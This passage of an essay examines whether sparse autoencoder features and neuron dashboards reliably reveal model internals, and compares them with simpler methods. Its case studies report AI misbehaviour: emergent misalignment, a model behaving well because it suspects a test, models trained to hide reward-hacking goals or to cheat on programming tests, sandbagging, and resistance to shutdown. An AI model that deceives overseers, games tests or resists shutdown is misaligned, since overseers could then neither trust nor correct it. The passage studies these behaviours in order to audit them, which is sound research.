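In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the SAE itself rather than randomising the language model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity so that it had every chance of recovering these directions.

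In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction therefore did not show whether an SAE had found the true directions. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, which shows that the task was solvable, but one of the other types found 3 out of 3,200.

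The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions, which helps reconcile their low recovery with their high explained variance. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity. The result is therefore less damaging for someone studying a model's everyday concepts than for someone browsing for rare and unexpected ones, which the SAEs mostly missed. It is uncertain how far this applies to real models, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and TopK's advantage disappeared on real models.

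#### Random baselines on real models

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three partly random versions. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. One version had a fixed random decoder, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

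The table gives results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a named concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without affecting other facts about it.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
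| Normal SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen SAE were almost as accurate as those for the normal SAE (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs themselves.

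The summary that the baselines "match" normal SAEs is too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two models and several layers, the normal SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training can therefore turn a soft-frozen direction far towards a concept, though the direction has almost no chance of matching the concept exactly.

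The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for browsing, because the encoder determines which passages appear on a dashboard. The other two versions trained the encoder, so their readable examples aren't surprising. With a random encoder, about 30% of features still had label scores above 0.7. This is much worse than a normal SAE, but at that rate an SAE with tens of thousands of features could have thousands of fairly readable dashboards without any encoder training. The reason is probably similar to the one for BERT's random directions. The language model's activations already place related text close together, so many random directions will pick out some of that structure.

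### The argument from surprising structure

Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure counts as evidence only if the pattern couldn't have come from the instrument or anything else involved. The null models show that the patterns people see on dashboards often fail this condition. When a random network produces a page full of one word, the pattern comes from the text. A random encoder can also produce a coherent page from a trained model. That pattern may well reflect something the model learned, but it doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units.

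Despite the null results, the argument still works for patterns that a suitable null model doesn't produce. Good candidates are features that respond to one idea across many different wordings, have accurate labels and appear only in trained networks. A researcher impressed by a page should look for equally impressive pages in an SAE trained on a random network. To test whether the SAE's choice of this particular feature was arbitrary, they should also look in an SAE with a random encoder. If they find no match in either, the page is much stronger evidence than its appearance alone would be.

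### Whether readable features are better for steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are more useful for steering. They used 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability by how well labels predicted its features' activations. To score steering, they had a language model rate whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score ran from 0 to 2 and was low if any of the three ratings was low.

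The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for those with many active features.

Most features steered badly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17. When the researchers selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word, average scores roughly doubled, to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between steering scores and SAE interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A feature's effect on the output was therefore a much better guide to how well it steered than the interpretability of the SAE it came from.

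This test compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that the clearest features within one SAE steer no better than the muddled ones. It does fit the earlier result that GPT-4's labels were poor at finding the neurons that affected a model's answers. A feature may reliably fire on text about cake but do little to make the model write about cake.

### What a page supports, and what each test adds

A reader with only a list of top examples can reasonably conclude that the feature's strongest activations in the text searched have something in common. If the passages use varied words, the reader has some reason to think that the model learned the connection. The reader can't estimate from the list how often the label is right, how much of the concept the feature covers, or what the feature does to the output.

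The quickest improvement is to read a random sample of all the firings instead of the strongest ones. In the invented example, about 7 of 20 random firings would be about contracts, compared with 19 of the top 20. Twenty random passages take no longer to read than the top 20, and although they give only a rough estimate, they are enough to show that the label is badly wrong. If the strong firings fit the label and the weak ones don't, the researcher can keep it for strong firings only.

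Even a perfect sample of firings can't show what the feature misses. To find those misses, the researcher has to collect text about contracts without using the feature, then see where it fires. In the example, it would fire on about 6 of 20 mentions. This test matters most to anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector, because when a feature with 30% recall doesn't fire, that is very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

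Held-out text, meaning text not used to form the description, can reveal a different mistake, where the reader saw a theme in a few passages by chance. Text from the same source as the dashboard can do this, but it won't reveal the problem with neuron 221, whose theme was consistent within each collection. For that, the researcher needs another kind of text, such as fiction or computer code if the dashboard used news.

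Only an intervention can show whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. Making a feature much stronger than usual shows what effects its direction can have, while removing it or swapping in its value from another prompt is a better test of what the model normally uses it for. The researcher should also make the same change to random features or directions, because any disturbance to the model might produce the same effect. Tests on text are still necessary, since a feature that reliably makes the model write about contracts may activate mostly on other things.

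## Whether browsing finds what simpler methods miss

Even a correct reading of a feature is little use if a researcher could have learned the same thing faster without an SAE. Simpler methods usually work better when researchers can name what they are looking for, as DeepMind's probing experiment showed. Defenders of SAEs mostly accept this, but argue that features are valuable when nobody knows what to look for. Their evidence includes a few well-known discoveries. How far these support browsing depends on how researchers made them and whether a simpler method would have worked too.

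### Acting on concepts and discovering them

In a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have failed at tasks where the researcher supplies the concept and succeeded at tasks where the researcher is trying to discover it. The first kind includes checking whether a text mentions dogs and steering a model to flatter people more. The second includes finding out what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

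The best-known failures fit this description. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on categories they had chosen beforehand, such as basketball players. In another large comparison, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and just asking a language model, detected 500 named concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) also beat the SAE at steering.

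One of the successes came from Movva and others' research on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, kept the features that predicted how much readers engaged with each one, and had a language model label those features. Each label became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or prompting a language model, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

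The other main success came when Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE to study a language model writing a rhyming couplet. When the model had just finished a line ending in "grab it", a feature for words that rhyme with "it" and a feature for "rabbit" were both active. The model then ended its next line with "rabbit". This suggested that it had planned the rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

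Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a narrow sense. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. The SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick the ones that predict clicks.

An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection or steering. A feature that misses half the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it may still give a researcher the idea that surprise matters. The researcher can then mark every headline as surprising or not, without using the feature, and check whether surprise predicts clicks. Detection and steering have no such later step to catch the feature's mistakes.

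The distinction explains the existing results fairly well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, so it has yet to be confirmed on new cases. They acknowledge that results on known concepts are increasingly positive. They also concede that someone could accept the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case the distinction would be a poor reason to do more SAE research.

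The headline study is good evidence that SAE features can reveal things simpler methods miss, because the researchers also ran the simpler methods. However, its finding is about headlines, not the inner workings of a model. The headline and rhyming studies both began with a fixed question, so neither gives a reason to open dashboards at random.

### Names a model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied why language models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar things. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

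They then scored every SAE feature in every layer. For unknown names, the score was

s = (share of unknown names on which the feature fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

For known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. A feature that worked only for films could still score well on average, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories. A feature that scored 0.5 on all four would rank above one that scored 0.9 on three and 0.2 on songs. The top feature for unknown names fired on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

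The researchers tested the two winning features on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the feature for unknown names fired more often on these songs and the feature for known names less often. They also steered the models, using random features as a control. Amplifying the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

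The features clearly affect whether the model answers, but what they represent is less certain. Names that a model knows nothing about also tend to be rare, so a feature that responds to unfamiliar-looking names could pass many of the same tests. The researchers also discarded names that fell between known and unknown, which were the cases most likely to show whether the features track the model's knowledge or how familiar a name looks.

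This was directed search, because the researchers began with a labelled list and ranked every feature against it. They used a similar method to look for features that predict wrong answers, ranking features by how differently they fired before right and wrong answers. The top feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. Its Neuronpedia dashboard helped to explain this result. The top examples there included a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

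The paper mainly compares its features with random features, not with a linear probe, although the labelled list would have been enough to train such a probe. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work in which the performance of probes on the activations for an entity's name correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about that entity. The SAE made it easy to find one direction that worked for players, films, cities and songs, but a probe trained on all four might have found a similar one.

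### The persona behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This was puzzling because writing insecure code seems very different from being generally evil. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to find out what had changed inside the model.

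The OpenAI team ran 44 prompts, including one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on various kinds of bad advice. For each of the SAE's 2.1 million features, they measured how much its average activation had risen, and they kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then amplified each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten features stood out for making the model misaligned while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The researchers interpreted the features only after these tests, by reading their top examples and automated labels.

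The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, fired on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. This suggested an explanation: the model had learned about many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways.

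This is the best example of an unexpected discovery among the well-known cases. The researchers looked at which features had changed and which of those affected the behaviour. Sarcasm was among the results, though they hadn't searched for it.

Someone opening pages at random would have had little chance of finding it. If k of N pages are relevant, a reader who never opens the same page twice must open (N + 1)/(k + 1) pages on average to reach a relevant one. With 2.1 million pages and ten relevant features, that is about 190,000 pages, or around 3,200 hours at a minute each. Even after reaching a page of villains' dialogue, the reader would have no particular reason to connect it with insecure code.

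Wang and colleagues also tried a search closer to browsing. They ignored the prompts known to reveal misalignment and ranked features only by how much they had changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were all in the top 100. A person could read the pages for 100 features in an afternoon and might well notice these four. But the team did not know how well they could identify the features that cause misbehaviour without knowing in advance what the misbehaviour was.

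The strongest checks used experiments as well as reading. Suppressing the features made misaligned models behave better. The toxic persona feature also became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the team's misalignment test. This suggests the feature could give early warning of misalignment that the test would miss.

A simpler method also worked. Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted its average over its aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. The OpenAI team wrote that they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler approaches like this one, but that is their impression, not a measured comparison.

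A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), reports a weakness in the simpler method. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction improved its behavior, but removing the direction taken from a version fine-tuned on insecure code made its behavior worse. The OpenAI features worked across several misaligned versions of GPT-4o. This may be an advantage, but nobody has shown it by testing both methods on the same models.

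The choice of features can also favour the persona explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features by how much they shift in fine-tuning and takes 200 in each direction for each domain. The researchers then pick features by hand, prioritising those with labels about jailbreaks, harmful content or a mocking tone. This makes sense for a study of persona features, but they could easily miss a feature with an unexpected label.

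### A model that suspects a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran it through 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it might be in a test. So before the researchers looked at any features, they already suspected that the model might be behaving well partly because it thought someone was testing it.

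The team trained an SAE on the model and ranked features by how much their activity rose between an early stage of training and the final version. On the scenarios designed to tempt the model, the top-ten lists included features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. They also included features for punctuation in data files and for JavaScript code. The researchers had to decide which features mattered, and picked four that seemed related to being tested.

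They found six more by less systematic means, such as looking at which features were active when the model wrote about being tested. This was more exploratory than working down a ranking, but they still knew what they were looking for.

The simpler method needed only pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt introduced a fictional scenario and the second a real one. The researchers got a direction by subtracting the model's activations on the second prompt from those on the first. They made four directions this way, then tested all 14 by subtracting each from the model's activations during the scenarios.

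Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Subtracting ten random features never caused misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't due to disturbance alone. This experiment is the source of the often-repeated result that Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when its awareness of being tested was suppressed.

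The 8% figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test. It is close to the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength by hand to make the effects easier to see. Even if the direction had been chosen in advance, 8 cases in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%. On another set of scenarios the rate rose to only a few percent, and on a third it stayed at zero. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the directions represented good behaviour itself as well as awareness of being tested.

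SAE features had no clear advantage here. In longer, more varied audits, steering with either the feature for fake or suspicious content or the direction from the fictional-versus-real prompts increased several kinds of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team concluded that SAEs had not beaten plain steering, despite years of work aimed partly at finding cleaner directions. This is the result to expect from Peng and colleagues' distinction, because the researchers could already name the concept when they steered the model.

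Another method that doesn't need an SAE also helped to show that the model's awareness of tests had grown. It exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model by changing the scores they give to possible next words:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model unchanged, and a higher α makes the words it favours more than the old model did even more likely. In the test scenarios, this method made Sonnet 4.5 say more often, and often earlier in its answer, that it was being tested. However, the method gave no list of related concepts. Few researchers would have thought to write a pair of prompts about online discussions of AI safety, so the SAE may have pointed to something the simpler methods would have missed.

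### A model with a hidden goal

In the hidden-goal case, Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They then challenged four teams who hadn't been told about the goal to find it, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

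Some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and traced it to the model's training data, according to Wang and colleagues. This is better evidence for discovery than a test on a named concept, because the investigators could not have trained a probe for a goal they hadn't thought of. Three of the four teams succeeded, but this is not a success rate for SAEs, since not all the teams relied on them. The teams were also trying to find out what was wrong with the model, which gave them a reason to follow up some features and ignore others.

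*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that later took on the same challenge with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. In one example, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing the model. The clue from inside the model was vague, but it was useful because the agent could check it against the model's answers.

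Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, was the simpler method that caught up. The searcher enters a description, and the program returns the training documents whose numerical representations are closest to the description's. In a discussion of DeepMind's SAE results, Marks wrote that semantic search had turned out to be a good baseline in the hidden-goal challenge. The searcher still needs some idea of what to search for, but a broad query may turn up strange documents that help the searcher write a better one.

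### Who gets the credit

The table sets out how researchers made each discovery.

| Discovery | How they found it | How they checked it | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown names | Ranked all features against a labelled list of names | Steering, random features, newly released songs | A probe was possible, but the main comparisons used random features |
| Toxic persona | Ranked features by change after fine-tuning, then by steering effect | Suppressing the features in misaligned models | Difference of averages worked, but did not always transfer |
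| Awareness of being tested | Ranked features by change during training, with some looser searches | Steering, random features, several sets of scenarios | Pairs of short prompts did about as well |
| Hidden goal | Some teams used SAEs and traced the behaviour to training data | Comparison with the goal the researchers had trained in | Semantic search of the training data also did well |

None of these is a documented case of someone finding the answer by browsing dashboards without a question. In three of them, the researchers used a ranking or comparison to narrow the features to a number they could read through. The hidden-goal teams began with less information, but they too were investigating a single model they had reason to suspect. Most of the credit for finding these features should therefore go to directed search.

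The researchers still had to read dashboards once they had a short list. The ranking put features for suspicious content alongside features for punctuation, and someone had to see which were relevant. Likewise, the OpenAI team used measurements to find ten features that caused misalignment, but had to read the examples to see that many of them concerned sarcasm. Long experience of browsing may make people better at this, though none of the four cases tests that.

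Published methods may also leave out some of browsing's contribution. A researcher who has a hunch after hours of reading will probably test it with a proper dataset and report the test. Google DeepMind's team describes the work on known and unknown names as an exploratory project, so the idea may not have begun with the ranking in the paper. Browsing could have produced the idea, but the team's description doesn't show that it did, or that other ways of exploring would have missed it.

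### What happened when researchers compared the tools

Marks argues that a good baseline can lower the value of an earlier discovery in two ways. It may show that the task was easier than it looked, which makes the SAE's success less impressive, or that fewer problems need interpretability than researchers thought. He considers semantic search mainly an example of the second, because it showed that people can learn more from training data without looking inside the model than he had realised.

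The AuditBench study compared the tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

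The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. SAEs helped little on any type of model in the study. The SAE tool gave the agent features that were active on 50 general prompts, with incoherent results filtered out. Nobody had ranked these features by a suspected behaviour, so using the tool was closer to open-ended browsing than most of the famous discoveries were.

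SAEs did help in some cases. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAE features. It saw features about regulation and criticism of government, then asked the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. But two of the tools that use varied openings, and have no access to activations, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

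In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE tool found directly relevant features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An experienced person might have done better, so the low success rate partly reflects the limits of this agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and not only those of SAEs.

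The models in AuditBench may also differ from those that researchers most want to investigate, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each behaviour into them. The best tools did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The simpler tools were better on average, but on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

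Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with behaviours nobody had planted. They collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. The result covers a broader group of tools than SAE dashboards, but it adds to the evidence that looking inside a model is often no better than carefully reading what it wrote.

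### If models reason less in words

In the discussion with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team accepted that people can answer many questions about why a model did something without looking inside it. He still considered interpretability worthwhile because these simpler methods might not keep working.

Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which strengthens this reply. The DeepMind team's explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown depended on written reasoning.

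However, the reply supports interpretability in general more than it supports browsing features. Semantic search works on training data, so it doesn't depend on what a model writes while it reasons. A linear probe and a difference of averages use activations directly. If models stop writing out their reasoning, investigators lose one important simple method, but they can still compare an SAE with these others.

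Some problems may already be too hard for an investigator who can only talk to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The models' outputs alone were not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging. Dashboards would have the best chance of helping in cases like this, but to show that they help, researchers would have to compare them with other methods that also use activations.

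### How much value lies in the unforeseen

People who disagree about browsing may also disagree about which problems interpretability should solve. Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from problems nobody anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and his DeepMind colleague thought nearly all of it came from such problems. Nanda had written that most of the good applications of SAEs were generating hypotheses and making discoveries. He leaned towards thinking that this should be the field's central focus, but could see good arguments on both sides.

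Marks gives an example of a problem that people can foresee but may be unable to solve with labelled data. Suppose a model gives correct answers in every case that people can check. It may be reporting what it believes or what it expects people to believe. Both produce the same answers in all the available data, so a probe trained on that data can't be relied on to tell them apart. If the model uses different features for the two, a researcher who understands those features might be able to tell which one the model is reporting.

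The DeepMind team's doubts about SAEs also matter less to Marks because he never expected a complete account of a model. Many people had hoped for what he calls "enumerative safety", which would involve an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. That hope would have been a strong reason to read through a whole dictionary of features. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

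If Marks is right that most of interpretability's value comes from problems where the researcher already knows what to look for, there is little need to open feature pages at random. The researcher still has to read dashboards well enough to distinguish the model's representation of what is true from its representation of what people want to hear. If more of the value lies in unforeseen problems, open-ended browsing could play a larger role. But comparing models is an alternative, and the OpenAI team found sarcasm that way without having to suspect it first.

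## A test case: neurons called tangled in 2020 and readable in 2026

Defenders of browsing can accept that first impressions are often wrong, as long as researchers who keep looking eventually notice their mistakes. In one well-documented case, a group of researchers examined an image-recognition network neuron by neuron and, in 2020, published two examples of neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things. In 2026, after many more months of studying neurons, one of the researchers wrote that the group had misread both.

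### The cat, the car and the dogs

*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, examined the network InceptionV1. Much of what the researchers saw was orderly. For instance, they could follow how the network built a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. But one neuron, 4e:55, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common.

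The other example was a circuit, a set of neurons and the connections between them. A neuron that detected cars appeared to spread its signal over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was short of neurons and was storing the car signal in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. They called this superposition, and the two examples became standard evidence for it.

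Researchers who accepted this reading had a strong reason to stop studying neurons directly. If a network puts concepts in the same neuron only because they rarely interfere, knowing one of them reveals almost nothing about the others. Researchers would first have to separate the concepts with a second network, such as an SAE. Later work on the same network seemed to support this view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs could split some of its polysemantic neurons into features with more consistent meanings.

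*Curve detectors*, also part of the 2020 research, studied a different group of neurons more carefully. It sorted images by how strongly they activated InceptionV1's curve neurons, including images that activated them only weakly. The weak activations came from edges and angles, which are a natural extension of curves, so any unrelated second function would have to be rare. The article also warns that reading the synthetic images used to study neurons "is a bit of a skill".

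### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so benefits if people believe that networks are readable. He published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He calls the 26,000-word piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of Cammarata's essay, explains how he came to reinterpret neuron 4e:55. In 2020, researchers studied neurons partly by having a program adjust an image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1 had learned from many photographs of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not the neuron had anything to do with animals. Cammarata's team constrained the program to produce images that activated the network more as real photographs do, and also looked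 at what suppressed the neuron most.

Under the new interpretation, the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from fireboats activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The V reading is better supported than a theme that only fits the top examples. Flames and fireboats contain a V without a cat or a car, so they help distinguish the new reading from the old one. The opposite check would use cats and cars photographed so that no V is visible. Round faces suppress the neuron, which is a partial check of this kind, and a plain drawing of a V would be another check.

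For the dog neurons, the team traced signals through the circuit and switched parts of it off. They concluded that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical. Dogs dominated the earlier synthetic images because dogs dominated the training photographs. A car seen from the front would activate such neurons because it also faces the camera and looks symmetrical. Cammarata adds that the superposition account requires a later neuron to separate the car from the combination, and none does. He also writes that this was the only such circuit the group showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

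According to Leiphone, he also tested a network that was short of neurons, by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable but responded more broadly, whereas they should have been hard to read if a crowded network packs unrelated concepts together. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors, each of which had responded to curves at a different angle. Features from an SAE responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although the SAE was meant to make them narrower.

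The squeeze test is good evidence against a simple prediction of superposition, but it used an early layer that detects simple shapes. Curves at different angles have an obvious broader category to merge into, but it is less clear what a network would do with ten neurons for unrelated topics such as tax law, Korean grammar and football results.

InceptionV1's last layer did look incoherent in 2020, and Cammarata blames its architecture as well as the old tools. When he trained a network of the same size on the same data with newer architectural improvements, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image network, the main directions in which activations vary gave more complete and more understandable explanations than the neurons did. Cammarata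 could blame this on AlexNet's age too, but his claim that neural networks are already clean still doesn't hold for every network.

Even if he is right about both examples, superposition could still occur elsewhere, but polysemantic neurons alone wouldn't prove that it does. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. In one, the network's concepts are directions at right angles to one another that don't line up with its neurons. Someone who read those neurons one by one would see mixtures of concepts, even though the network represents no more concepts than it has neurons.

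### How a neuron could come to mean several things

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. In this account, a neuron first detects something narrow, then begins to detect other things, each related to something it already detects. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Anyone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

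The danger is that a chain of associations can connect almost anything. If every concept has 30 plausible neighbours, a chain of three links can reach up to 30³, or 27,000, concepts. A researcher who knows that a neuron responds to two unrelated things could then usually invent the steps between them. In Leiphone's example, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli, but a similar chain could probably lead to almost any other vegetable.

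Observing the neuron during training would help test the idea. Recursive generalization predicts that the neuron will respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", while superposition allows it to acquire an unrelated concept without any link. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and writes that the pattern "holds up everywhere I've seen". A stricter test would ask people to find links within sets of concepts, with the set one neuron acquired mixed in with sets that each combine concepts from different neurons. If people found equally convincing chains in the combined sets, the real chains would be little evidence of recursive generalization.

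### From 2% to 90%

In 2023, most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure.

The neurons in older language models output almost nothing below zero, but a neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts these two sides, or poles, separately. He estimated in 2026 that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have a single main job, in many cases with a few minor extensions. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%.

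This makes the figure less impressive than it looks beside the old ones. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs in total, and a rater who looked at both poles together might call them polysemantic. The 2023 figures also come from other models (a tiny research model and GPT-2 XL), so the comparison can't show how much of the change is due to better tools, newer models or a more lenient definition of "one job".

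Cammarata himself calls the audits preliminary and explains that the share depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes. A neuron for Donald Trump looks simple on strong activations, but it also responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat". The team's tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. In the small sets he examined more closely, he judged that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, based on their strong activations. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early reviewers wanted a rough number.

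The remaining 2–4% of poles could also matter. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Cammarata offers the estimate as a rough indication of what kind of thing a network is, and it works for that purpose. But it would not reassure someone looking for a rare and dangerous mechanism, which may well be among the poles nobody understands.

### Testing neurons in language models

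Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. Sparsity was one of the main advantages SAEs were supposed to have, so the result removes a reason for using them. It doesn't establish what the neurons in a circuit mean, since a circuit could consist of a few neurons that nobody can describe.

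#### Goodfire's companion paper

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model processed text, its average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which suggests that researchers can understand most of its influence by understanding its strong activations.

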